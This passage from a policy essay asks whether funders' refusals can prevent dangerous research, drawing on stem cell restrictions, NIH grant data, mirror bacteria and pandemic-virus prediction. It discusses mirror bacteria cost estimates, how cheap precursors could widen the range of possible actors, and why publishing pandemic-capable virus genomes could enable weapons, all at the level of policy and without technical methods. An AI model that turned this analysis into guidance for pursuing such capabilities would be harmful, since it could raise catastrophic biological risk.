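The American share was at least as high in the restricted field as in the other two, so Vakili and colleagues found no significant effect on the total amount of American research. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) also reported that the American contribution had stayed high throughout the decade.

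This can be reconciled with the earlier study. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 papers in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so a fall that was mostly over by 2004 barely changes a share calculated over the whole decade. Also, one group counted papers that cited the founding discoveries, while the other counted papers about the cells themselves. The citation study is better for dating the fall, although its baseline is only about three years long. The publication count is better evidence that the fall left no lasting gap.

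The table also lets us compare refusing to fund research with outlawing it. Constrained countries produced 28% of papers on other stem cells but only 11% on human embryonic ones, while the United States, which only withheld federal money, shows no such gap. Deciding which countries were constrained took some judgement. For example, Vakili and colleagues put Japan in that group, while Moon and Cho classed it as permissive. Without Japan, the figures are 19% and 7%, so the gap remains. Countries with strict laws may also have had fewer scientists and donors interested in the research, so the law may not be the only cause.

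Within the United States, research became concentrated in the states that funded it. Publication trends were similar across the states until about 2007. After that, output rose quickly in the five that had started funding in 2005 or 2006 and declined in those that never did. California accounted for 30% of American papers. American scientists also collaborated 3.9 times as often with colleagues in flexible countries as with colleagues in constrained countries, compared with 1.5 times as often in the other two fields.

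The policy may have encouraged foreign competitors too. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described the field as a strategic opportunity because countries like the United States were reluctant to pursue it. A government that withdraws for ethical reasons may therefore encourage others that do not share its objection to enter the field.

All these totals combine work that the policy targeted with work that it left nearly untouched, so Moon and Cho separated the two. Most papers were about getting stem cells to develop into particular tissues, which a scientist could often study with an approved line. Federal money could not pay for deriving new lines, and the American share of publications on this work fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005. Over the same years, the American share of research on turning the cells into other tissues rose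 from 25% to 32%.

The fall reflects only two American papers in the earlier period and five in the later one, while other countries increased their output much faster. Four of the five had foreign co-authors. In 2006–2008 there were 30 American papers and the share was back up to 27%, even though the federal government still refused to pay for new lines. The evidence therefore suggests that even the work at the centre of the restriction was delayed by several years in one country and moved elsewhere in the meantime.

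### How scientists cope with ordinary losses

A scientist can be refused a grant without anyone objecting to the work, and can then look for money elsewhere. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied all applications for standard NIH research grants from 1980 to 2000. Successful applicants tend to have better proposals, so simply comparing them with unsuccessful ones would exaggerate the effect of the money. Jacob and Lefgren therefore compared applicants with nearly the same scores on either side of the funding cut-off.

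A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Applicants who missed out must therefore have published about fourteen papers each. Jacob and Lefgren attribute this to a competitive market for research funding, in which scientists who lose one grant usually find another.

This is good evidence that researchers continue to work after a rejection, but weaker evidence that the rejected project continues, because a scientist can publish at the same rate while working on something else. Unsuccessful applicants could also apply to the NIH again, so some of the replacement funding may have come from the funder that had turned them down. When a funder withdraws from a whole subject, researchers can no longer get funding from it for work on that subject.

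How easily scientists change subject therefore matters. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH competitions for research on narrow topics, such as treatments for opioid abuse, to see which scientists would change direction for money. They were far more likely to apply if the topic was close to their existing work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being among the closest 1% was about 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money on offer made much less difference.

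In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, an earlier summary of the research, Myers (2019) estimated that scientists would need to expect about $4 million before changing what they study by 30%, which is more than any common NIH grant provides. He also compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the target topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

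These switching costs can weaken a restriction at first and strengthen it later. Soon after a funder withdraws, researchers have a strong reason to look for another funder for nearly the same work, as many stem cell scientists did. If nobody else pays and the researchers eventually move on, a funder who later wants to restart the field has to pay to bring people back. A funder can try to speed up the move by paying scientists to switch to safer work, which is much cheaper when the new topic is close to their old one.

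In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* (2025), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Danielle Li, Bhaven Sampat and Matt Clancy studied funding losses by starting with finished drugs. They used reviewers' scores to identify the NIH grants from 1980 to 2007 that a 40% smaller budget would have eliminated. Then they searched for links between those grants and the patents on 557 small-molecule drugs that American regulators approved from 2000 to 2023.

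Only 14 drugs had patents that acknowledged support from the grants at risk, but 51.4% of the 557 drugs had a patent citing at least one publication funded by those grants. Because a single citation can be incidental, the economists also counted the drugs for which at least a quarter of the citations were to at-risk research. They found 65, or 11.7%, as MIT News reports in *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*. The economists caution that citing research does not mean the drug "could never have been developed in its absence".

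The calculation measures how much later work drew on the grants, but it does not account for the replacement funding that some of that research would have found. Jacob and Lefgren's result suggests that many of the scientists would have managed without the grants. However, the applicants they studied lost grants individually, while the rest of the funding system continued as usual. If the largest funder of biomedical research cut its budget by 40%, thousands of scientists would compete for the same foundation and university money, and far fewer could replace what they had lost.

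When a funder abandons one small, dangerous field, other funders have plenty of money to meet the field's needs, so the work's survival depends on whether they are willing to pay for it.

### The American grant terminations of 2025

A much larger withdrawal began in early 2025, when the NIH unexpectedly terminated 2,291 active grants and withdrew $2.45 billion, according to *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Higher Ed Dive reports from the same analysis that early-career researchers were more likely to depend on a single grant, which left them with less to fall back on. Similarly, in the stem cell case, the institutions with the best access to other money recovered first.

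Research on the terminations has so far concentrated on who lost money, and publications won't show for years how much of the work continued elsewhere. Experienced people may leave research for good. In Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026), a 60-year-old Harvard scientist with an empty laboratory estimates that losing his funding set him back by a decade, and thinks this is "probably not recoverable" at his stage of career. He would like a younger biologist to take over the laboratory, but Harvard has frozen hiring. We can't tell from one case how common this is.

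The terminations could eventually provide a better test than stem cells did. Officials terminated many of the grants because of their topics, and some of those topics, such as health inequalities, offer companies little to sell. Over the next decade, observers could see whether foundations, states or other countries take up this research. The results will be hard to interpret, though. CIDRAP News' *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest* notes that some of the grants were reinstated after a court ruling in June 2025. The government also cut many fields at once, so the displaced scientists are competing for help.

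### What a fair test would need

Furman and colleagues expected scientists to get around a funding restriction most successfully when their field is exciting, other money is available, and they disagree with the reasons for the restriction. Stem cell research met all three conditions. Patients and companies hoped for treatments, and several governments wanted to lead the field. The field's recovery is strong evidence that replacement funding appears when others want the result, but weak evidence about what would happen in a field that offers no product and whose own researchers think it dangerous.

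The case could not have tested prevention anyway, because Thomson had isolated the cells three years before the policy. The open question was who would develop the capability further. A proper test would have to begin before anyone had achieved the dangerous result.

It would also have to measure progress towards that result instead of counting papers. One successful laboratory can be enough to create a capability, and its paper would barely affect a national total. Papers can also overstate progress. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk announced that he had derived stem cells matched to individual patients, which alarmed American scientists who feared falling behind, but the claim was fraudulent. Companies have less reason to publish than universities, so research that moves to companies may appear to have stopped. Experts could instead agree on a list of technical milestones in advance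 and check each year whether anyone had reached them.

Researchers would also have to establish beforehand that no company or state had an interest in the work, then record who applied for replacement money and who refused to provide it. The funder's reason for leaving also matters, because a funder may abandon a subject that has stopped making progress, and then the work might have ended anyway. How others see that reason may matter too. The American pause on funding for experiments that enhance viruses, for example, rested on safety concerns that other governments could share more easily than a moral objection to using embryos.

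Finding a comparison field would be difficult. It should closely resemble the restricted field in age, size and methods, but displaced scientists can move more easily into a similar field, which would skew the comparison. Because abandoned fields leave few records, the cases should come from an old list of everything a funder supported, not from the restrictions that people remember.

A reliable fifty-year stop requires the annual chance of a restart to be about 0.1% or lower, which even a well-designed study would struggle to show. If one field stays inactive for ten years, its annual chance of a restart could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the chance is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 field-years without a restart, such as 100 comparable fields watched for 30 years. There are far fewer comparable fields than that, so a judgement about any particular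 field has to depend mainly on what is known about its possible funders and their reasons for refusing.

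## Mirror bacteria, a capability with few funders

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. It has little obvious market, the known funders of early work towards it were a few public agencies, and many of the scientists who once hoped to build one now want to stop anyone from doing so. These facts make it the clearest current candidate for prevention. The case for prevention is weaker for some of its precursors, which companies may want for other purposes.

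### What mirror bacteria would be

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. Known life overwhelmingly uses one form of each. Its DNA consists of "right-handed" units and its proteins of "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made entirely of the opposite forms. It could not evolve from ordinary life, because evolution works in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once.

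Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024) that mirror bacteria could be catastrophic. The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and several people who had wanted to create mirror life. Many of them also worked on the 299-page *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, which sets out the evidence.

Adamala and colleagues argue that immune systems might fail to clear mirror bacteria, because they rely heavily on the shape of a microbe's molecules and mirror-image molecules would fit their receptors badly. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy body clears them. Mirror bacteria that were not cleared might multiply until they killed their host. Animals and plants seem to have similar weaknesses, so one organism could threaten a very wide range of species. The viruses that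 kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microscopic predators might be unable to eat them, so they could spread like an invasive species. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans.

The scientists did not think safety measures would solve the problem. Accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories. Researchers could design a strain that survives only in the laboratory, but evolution or human error might undo that safeguard, and someone else could remove it on purpose. New medicines and resistant crops might protect some people, but nobody could deploy them across every ecosystem. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, with or without built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

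Most of the group had started out sceptical, and they called their analysis "necessarily uncertain". They thought the capability was at least a decade away. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

### What the organism would be worth

Mirror-image molecules have commercial appeal as drugs. The body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down, so they may last longer than ordinary drugs, and they may provoke less of an immune reaction. But a company doesn't need mirror bacteria to make them. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), researchers once proposed using mirror cells as factories for these molecules, and chemical methods have since improved so much that the cells are no longer needed. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who studies the origins of life and co-wrote the *Science* article, said the remaining reason to build a mirror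 cell is "just that it's a challenge".

In the market test, *V* is only what mirror bacteria would save compared with chemical synthesis. It excludes the value of the drugs, because companies can get the drugs without mirror bacteria. Arrow found the same limit on an inventor's royalty.

*Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary by Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), gives the nearest thing to a published cost. It suggests that a concerted effort and $500 million to $1 billion might produce mirror bacteria sooner than the ten years or more that scientists expect. Suppose a company had a 10% chance of success and could collect half of the savings. The savings would have to exceed $10 billion to $20 billion for the project to be worth funding. If the company also wanted a 10% annual return and expected to wait ten years, the savings would have to be about 2.6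 times as large. The chance of success and the company's share are invented, but the conclusion would change only if they were far too pessimistic.

Insurance could be another obstacle. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the legal scholar Alta Charo said that liability cover can determine whether work in high-risk areas is possible.

The market could still grow. Scientific American's *Deadly ‘reverse’ cells can destroy us unless scientists stop them* describes a hypothetical team in 2036 whose mirror-image drugs have done well in trials. The team turns to mirror bacteria to scale up production, much as drug companies already use ordinary bacteria to make insulin. The classification could plausibly change this way, since the savings from using mirror bacteria grow with sales of the drugs. There may be other uses. National Academies' *Supporting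 Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) includes a hypothetical mirror microorganism for storing carbon. Most of the benefit from storing carbon goes to people who don't pay for it, but a government that bought carbon removal would give the developer an income.

For now, a complete mirror bacterium fails the market test by a wide margin. It would be sensible to repeat the test whenever a mirror-image drug reaches the market and proves expensive to produce.

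### Who has paid, and who has refused

Several governments had supported early work before the scientists raised the alarm. Ireland reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded about $4 million to investigators who hoped to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, remembers an NSF workshop with 80 or 90 specialists. "Not one of us thought this was a bad idea," he said in The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*.

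Ornes (2026) reports in the MIT Technology Review article *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that public funders in China and Germany also paid for major projects in mirror biology. The European Commission supported a consortium with similar aims. At least four public funders have therefore paid for steps in this direction, so it would be wrong to assume that *q*, each funder's chance of paying, was always close to zero.

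These commitments were small compared with the likely cost of the organism. The NSF's $4 million is less than 1% of $500 million. An agency may fund exploratory work because it sounds exciting but be unwilling to pay for the whole project.

The scientists' change of mind matters more than the size of the grants. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, shared the NSF money and is now one of the most prominent opponents of mirror life. Ireland reports that the publicly funded projects have been scaled back or abandoned. Stem cell researchers got around the American funding limits partly because they rejected the reasons for them. With mirror life, many of the people best able to write a convincing proposal agree with the restriction, and a willing funder can't do much without applicants.

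Their agreement may be incomplete, and it may not last. Cuéllar and colleagues knew of nobody pursuing mirror bacteria in October 2025, but RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* notes that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. A new generation of researchers might find the challenge as attractive as Glass's colleagues did.

Funders have responded to the warning in different ways.

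| Funder | Earlier support for mirror biology | Public response |
|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation | about $4 million in 2019 | no refusal reported by name |
| National Natural Science Foundation of China | major projects | no refusal reported by name |
| German federal research ministry | major projects | no refusal reported by name |
| European Commission | a research consortium | no refusal reported by name |
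| Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | none reported | will not finance research leading to a mirror microorganism |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | none reported | "Why We Won't Fund Research Towards the Creation of Mirror Organisms" |
| UK Research and Innovation | none reported | lists mirror biology in its guidance on research with "potential misuse risk" |

Renaissance Philanthropy published its refusal under that title in November 2025. Ireland writes that several American funders have taken similar positions, some by refusing to pay for mirror life and others by asking their synthetic biology grantees to avoid enabling it. He doesn't name them in the article. The British guidance is weaker because it asks for care but doesn't rule the work out.

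The two foundations that have clearly refused to fund such work are not known to have paid for it before, so their refusals may not remove much money. But the refusals make it more embarrassing for another foundation to fund the work. Cuéllar and colleagues want as many funders as possible, especially the largest, to make the commitment, because researchers might otherwise "simply find a different, willing funder".

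A simple calculation supports their concern. Suppose ten funders could afford the project, and nine of them each have a 1% chance of paying for it over the next fifty years while the tenth has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one pays is about 27%. If the nine promise never to pay and keep their word, that chance falls to 20%. Persuading only the tenth would cut it to about 9%. An advocate with limited time should therefore focus on the funders most likely to pay for the project, even if they are the hardest to persuade.

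China is probably the most important uncertainty among the large public funders. Several scientists at Chinese institutions signed the *Science* article, including two from Tianjin and Shenzhen who work on synthetic biology. But Glass told Ornes that when the group briefed governments before publishing, it talked to the Chinese government "indirectly".

Demand from states needs a separate estimate. Mirror bacteria would be a poor weapon for most purposes, since they could infect the attacker's own people and crops. But governments have sometimes paid for weapons of doubtful military use, and the Soviet biological programme shows that a state can hide such work for a long time. Researchers at RAND have considered scenarios in which political tension leads a country to develop mirror life as a weapon. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many experts at first thought self-regulation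 might be enough, but after hearing the scenarios, many of them felt that current rules were inadequate.

### Agreement without a binding rule

Since the warning, scientists have largely agreed that mirror life should not be created. Participants at a 2025 conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA drew up a statement that nobody should create it unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. By April, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for governance to prevent its creation, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. At later meetings at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and in Manchester, scientists discussed which kinds of research to rule out.

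These meetings are not fully independent of one another. Several of the *Science* authors helped set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that supports discussion of the risks. The fund asked the National Academies to hold their September 2025 workshop, and it provides the secretariat for the Mirror Life Policy Working Group that the Carnegie Endowment convened. Its donors include the Sloan Foundation and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also helped pay for the technical report. These ties don't make the conclusions wrong, but a separate review is better evidence. Cuéllar and colleagues report that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis in 2025 and supported its key findings.

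UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The committee is advisory and its recommendation does not bind member states, though news reports sometimes attribute it to UNESCO as a whole. Charo pointed out at the National Academies workshop that no mechanism exists to enforce the moratorium, and that even the treaties on biological and chemical weapons offer limited assurance of compliance.

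In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board issued a brief on the dangers of mirror bacteria. The Carnegie working group plans to publish recommendations on where governments and scientific institutions could set limits, and the National University of Singapore is due to host another international meeting in autumn 2026. As of early October 2026, no government or treaty body appears to have adopted a binding ban on creating mirror bacteria.

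Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not at least introduced a moratorium. He would start with a rule he considers "completely uncontroversial", that scientists should not do research that leads directly to mirror life.

A pause on mirror life until there is "compelling evidence" of safety could amount to a permanent ban, since nobody has said what evidence would be enough. Human genome editing offers a precedent. The organisers of a 2015 summit proposed waiting for a "societal consensus" before anyone edited genes that children would inherit, but they didn't define it, which in Charo's view made the moratorium effectively a prohibition. People who want permanent prevention may be happy with that, but governments that agree to a pause ought to know whether they are accepting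 a temporary restriction or a permanent one.

### Where to draw the line among precursors

A ban on the finished organism would affect almost nobody today, and it would apply only after most of the difficult science had been done. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended preventing the production of some components, such as a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They also suggested considering a system to monitor purchases of certain materials. They proposed no new restrictions on ordinary research into mirror-image drugs and thought most research on synthetic cells should continue.

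The main dispute since then has been about the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Adamala and others would stop there, because she thinks the remaining path to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, disagrees. He expects mirror ribosomes to make medically useful molecules more efficiently than chemistry can, and he sees a fundamental gap between them and a living organism. "It is crucial to distinguish mirror-image molecular biology from mirror-image life," he told Ornes.

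Part of the disagreement is about how hard the remaining steps are, which nobody knows. The National Academies workshop listed among its open technical questions how hard it would be to get from a mirror ribosome to a self-replicating organism. Even Andrew Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin who doubts that mirror organisms will appear soon, suggested at the workshop that the ribosome might be a red line.

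It is harder to decide whether to restrict mirror ribosomes than mirror bacteria because the ribosomes have more commercial value. A mirror ribosome that worked outside a cell could supply drug companies with the molecules they want, giving them even less reason to build mirror bacteria. But it would also bring mirror bacteria closer and make them cheaper to build, and companies would have paid for that progress.

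The fall in cost is probably the greater danger, since prevention here does not depend on whether companies are tempted. Suppose the whole project would cost $500 million, and 95% of that would go to precursors that companies want for other reasons. Once companies had developed those, the last step would cost $25 million. If only ten funders can afford the full project and each has a 0.1% chance of paying for it, the chance that at least one does is 1%. If 500 governments, universities, companies and rich individuals can afford the last step, and each has the same 0.1% chance of paying for it, the chance that at least one does is 39%.

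The UN advisory board has similarly warned, in a passage quoted by BBC Science Focus, that continued progress could reduce the cost of mirror life, "increasing the range of actors who might attempt" to create it. Research on ordinary synthetic cells is also advancing. Frueh reports in *The Risks and Benefits of Synthetic Cells* that a team at the University of Minnesota has made simple cells that feed, grow and reproduce. Few people want to stop this work, because these are not mirror cells and many of their possible uses are harmless.

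Drawing the line early leaves more time and keeps the last step expensive, but it restricts research that has commercial backers and medical uses. Zhu and other scientists can then fairly object that they lose something under the rule. Drawing it late provokes less opposition but leaves fewer obstacles for a determined group. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some scientists may have a vested interest in protecting their own research, so they want people outside the field to help decide.

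Fady would rather nobody made mirror ribosomes, but as a compromise he could accept them if researchers used them only outside cells and never put them into a living organism or synthetic cell. Even if one laboratory kept to that condition, however, another could copy its published method and ignore it. Another approach is to agree in advance on when to pause. At the National Academies workshop, James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, argued for unambiguous technical milestones at which researchers would stop and review the evidence. *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, in Issues in Science and Technology, develops the same idea.

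A ban on mirror life will need careful wording, wherever the line is drawn. Charo gave examples of older bans that covered far more than intended. Some early laws against human cloning also prohibited laboratory work unrelated to producing a child. A careless definition of mirror life could likewise prohibit drug research and turn scientists who support the ban against it.

### Is the danger overstated?

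Some scientists think the danger has been overstated. David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, found the technical report more reasoned than the *Science* article, which he thought gave readers an inflated view of the danger. According to the American Association of Immunologists, he wanted more discussion of how the immune system might respond, what makes a microbe cause disease, and the many drugs that might help. Ellington expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with ordinary ones, and told Ornes he would put them at "about position 382 on my list" of things that might harm humanity.

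Other critics point out that some sugars on the surface of microbes already exist in both left- and right-handed forms, and the immune system recognises both. The technical report accepts that some defences depend less on handedness and might still work. It also says it is unclear whether the immune cells that swallow bacteria could kill mirror ones.

But an immune response has several stages, and a problem at an early one can undermine the rest. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was unworried at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he looked at the earlier stages, in which the body has to detect an invader before it makes many antibodies. Drugs also look less promising than Perrin suggested. Computer simulations at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience indicate that few existing antibiotics would work against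 mirror bacteria, though Ireland describes the evidence on immune evasion as less certain.

Nobody can settle the question by testing the organism, because everyone wants to avoid creating it. Participants at the National Academies workshop said significant evidence was lacking and disagreed about how mirror cells would fare in nature. But experiments on mirror-image molecules could show how immune systems respond to them without bringing anyone closer to creating the organism. Fady's centre has drawn up a list of questions that can be studied this way and is offering grants to answer them.

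A decision doesn't have to wait for those results, because the expected benefits are so small. Suppose mirror bacteria would be worth $10 billion, and a disaster would cost only as much as the world produces in a year, roughly $100 trillion. The expected loss from creating them would exceed the benefit if the chance of disaster were above 1 in 10,000. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist and one of the first people to investigate the danger, similarly told Ornes that the risk of losing humanity's whole future "is not worth any small fraction of the economy".

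By itself, that arithmetic would forbid almost anything for which somebody can imagine a large enough disaster, so it needs an independent reason to think the disaster plausible. The technical report gives a detailed one. The scientists who wrote it have asked others to find a mistake in it, and one of them, Sebastian Oehm, told Noema that nobody had. The argument is much stronger against the whole organism than against the mirror ribosome, which may have considerable benefits and poses a less direct danger.

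Zhu's main worry is that fear of mirror bacteria will stop useful chemistry. In a 2025 comment in Nature, he agreed that prohibiting the creation of dangerous molecules or organisms "should be uncontroversial", but warned that acting early against distant risks can be a slippery path. He would prefer general guidelines for all synthetic molecules and organisms that might threaten health, whether mirror-image or not. His opponents don't propose to stop most of the chemistry he wants to protect. The loss would come from a ban on mirror ribosomes, and its size depends on how much better they would be than chemical synthesis, which nobody can measure yet.

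### Whether publicity makes things worse

A public warning may give malicious people an idea they would not otherwise have had. Esvelt himself thinks that someone could turn mirror organisms into weapons. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Ellington questioned the value of raising an alarm so long before the technology exists.

The idea was already public, however. Chemists had pointed out in 1992 that mirror organisms would resist attack from normal life, and the NSF grant stated its aim openly. Keeping quiet was also risky, because the people closest to the work didn't understand the danger. Glass told Ornes that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the 2019 meeting where scientists recommended the project to the NSF. Chemists and synthetic biologists also knew little about each other's progress. *Biological risk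 from the mirror world* argues for openness because the threat can be avoided only if people know about it.

In the replacement test, publicity lowers *q* for responsible funders and may raise it for malicious ones. As long as the project costs hundreds of millions of dollars, hardly anyone outside governments and large institutions could pay for it, so a warning that persuades those institutions probably does more good than harm. A warning would be riskier if precursors made the last step cheap, because many more people could act on what they read.

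## Research that finds or enhances pandemic-capable viruses

Governments fund most research that looks for viruses capable of causing a pandemic or makes known viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The results are hard to sell, so companies have little reason to pay for this work, as with mirror bacteria. But its funders believe that it protects the public, and many virologists agree. When one funder withdraws, some scientists still want to continue and other governments still have a reason to pay them, which makes the research much harder to prevent.

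*Pandemic virus prediction* tries to work out which animal viruses could spread widely among people. The *gain-of-function research* that worries governments alters an infectious agent in ways that help it spread, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, researchers hope this work will help them predict how viruses will evolve, design vaccines and prepare other countermeasures.

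### Why restraining a few scientists might be enough

Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who helped raise the alarm about mirror life, wants governments to stop funding research that finds or enhances pandemic-capable viruses. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he reasons that a virus is of little use to an attacker who has no good reason to think it would spread. Perhaps a few hundred of the millions of viruses in nature could cause a pandemic, and identifying one requires laboratory evidence that other scientists trust.

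Terrorists mostly lack the skill to produce evidence that a virus could cause a pandemic. A rogue state could claim to have such evidence, but the data are easy to fake, so nobody would believe the claim until an independent laboratory confirmed it. Powerful states have the skill but little use for a weapon that would infect their own people. That leaves well-meaning scientists with public funding. If they identify such a virus and publish its genome, Esvelt thinks thousands of trained people could make it. A restriction therefore "need only prevent reputable but security-naive parties" from doing the work and disclosing the results.

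Only a few funders would need to be persuaded to stop. Esvelt counts fewer than a dozen powerful nations that have paid for such research. He says civilian agencies in the United States, the European Union, China, Japan and Germany have inadvertently supported work that could spread the ability to cause pandemics. In his December 2021 testimony to Congress, *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, he called the United States the largest spender and predicted that if it and its allies stopped, others probably wouldn't identify a pandemic-capable virus either, "at least for some years".

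That prediction is open to doubt, because the other governments have already shown that they will pay. If each of the remaining four has a 50% chance of continuing, the chance that at least one does is 94%. It falls to 19% if each government's chance is only 5%. Esvelt answers that these governments never considered the security risk and would change their minds once they did. He may be right, but the restriction would then depend on diplomacy as well as on American funding decisions.

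The argument is also weaker against secret state programmes than against terrorists. Esvelt acknowledges that the Soviet Union pursued biological weapons against its own interests. A government would need others to believe its evidence about a virus if it wanted to threaten them, but would only have to convince itself if it intended to use the virus.

### Esvelt's arithmetic

Esvelt also compares the benefit and harm of identifying a single virus. He estimates that nature holds more than a hundred pandemic-capable viruses for every severe pandemic in a typical century. Any one of them therefore has at most about a 1 in 100 chance of causing a natural pandemic in the next hundred years. Even if identifying the virus let officials prevent that pandemic with certainty, it would prevent at most about 0.01 pandemics on average.

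Esvelt weighs this against an assumed 1% chance each year that somebody would deliberately release the virus once its genome was public, which adds up to one expected release over a century. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research*, he concludes that the research would cause about a hundred times as many deaths as it prevented.

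If *r* is the annual chance of release, *s* is the chance of a natural pandemic from that virus within a century, and *e* is the share of that chance which identification removes, then

harm ÷ benefit = 100*r* ÷ (*s* × *e*)

Esvelt uses 1% for *r* and *s* and 100% for *e*. The table shows what happens when these values change.

| Assumptions | Natural pandemics prevented per century | Deliberate pandemics expected per century | Harm ÷ benefit |
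|---|---|---|---|
| Esvelt's figures | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Release is ten times less likely | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Scientists find viruses ten times likelier than average to reach people | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Both changes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Both changes, but identification prevents only a tenth of those pandemics | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |

The release figure has the least evidence. Esvelt bases it on people such as the virologist who led the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician who posted bombs to people he associated with modern technology. He calls the 1% figure "quite conservative". Such cases show that people with the motive and the ability exist, but not how often one would succeed. Some sceptics think attackers would lack *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that scientists acquire only through long experience. Esvelt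 replies that published methods have greatly reduced the need for it.

With his other figures unchanged, the annual chance of release would have to be below 1 in 10,000 for the benefit to exceed the harm. Someone who thinks the 1% estimate is ten times too high would still have to oppose the research, unless they also thought virus hunters were good at finding the most threatening viruses. Virus hunters do look for those viruses, so treating each discovery as a random draw probably understates the benefit.

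Esvelt accepts that once many viruses are public, the danger stops growing in proportion to their number, because attackers could handle only so many. If that limit is ten and scientists identify a hundred viruses, they could prevent one natural pandemic per century, against ten expected deliberate ones. The ratio of deliberate pandemics to prevented ones therefore falls from 100 to 10. This makes his case most persuasive for the first few viruses. In 2022, he thought the world didn't yet know of any that could credibly cause a new pandemic.

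Other omissions favour the research. The calculation leaves out laboratory accidents and assumes that a deliberate pandemic would be no worse than a natural one, although an attacker could start it in several places at once. It also assumes that the scientists publish. Esvelt argues that officials won't act on a warning unless they can see the evidence, so publishing brings both the benefit and the danger. But he also suggests that scientists could withhold the parts of a genome that someone would need to make the virus, while sharing enough for research on countermeasures. If that worked, it would lower *r* and keep some of the benefit, which would make an outright ban harder to justify.

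### What virologists say the research is for

Virologists value this research partly because learning which changes make a virus more dangerous could help health officials judge which animal outbreaks deserve the most attention. Some of that knowledge would also apply to viruses nobody has found yet. Esvelt's calculation leaves out these benefits.

However, the credit for general knowledge would have to be large. Five pandemics since 1889 have each killed more than a million people, a rate of roughly four per century. To balance one expected release per century, the general knowledge gained from identifying a single virus would have to prevent about a quarter of such pandemics. If the release risk were 0.1% a year, it would have to prevent about one in forty. That is easier to believe of a whole research programme than of one result.

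Supporters of prediction, such as the research organisation EcoHealth Alliance, also hope that identifying viruses early would limit contact between people and infected animals and give vaccine developers a head start. Esvelt doubts the second benefit, because Moderna designed its covid vaccine in less than two days. Also, no one can test how well a vaccine protects people from a virus that has never infected a human unless volunteers agree to be deliberately infected. The Moderna example is somewhat weaker than it sounds, since the design drew on years of research into related coronaviruses. But those viruses had already caused outbreaks in people, so the research didn't depend on predicting which animal virus would cause the next one.

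Virologists disagree about whether trying to predict pandemics is worthwhile. Esvelt's testimony cites a 2018 article in which Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued for spending the money on surveillance instead. Surveillance looks for infections that are already happening, and it can continue without anyone testing whether an animal virus could start a pandemic. Some questions about how viruses become dangerous, however, may be very hard to answer without studying dangerous changes, so basic knowledge is a more convincing reason for this research than surveillance.

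The burden a restriction imposes depends on how much research it covers. Esvelt says the work he wants to stop is considerably less than 1% of virology. Rules that officials can apply may have to cover much more than that, and they would then also burden scientists who do harmless but similar research.

### A pandemic test ban

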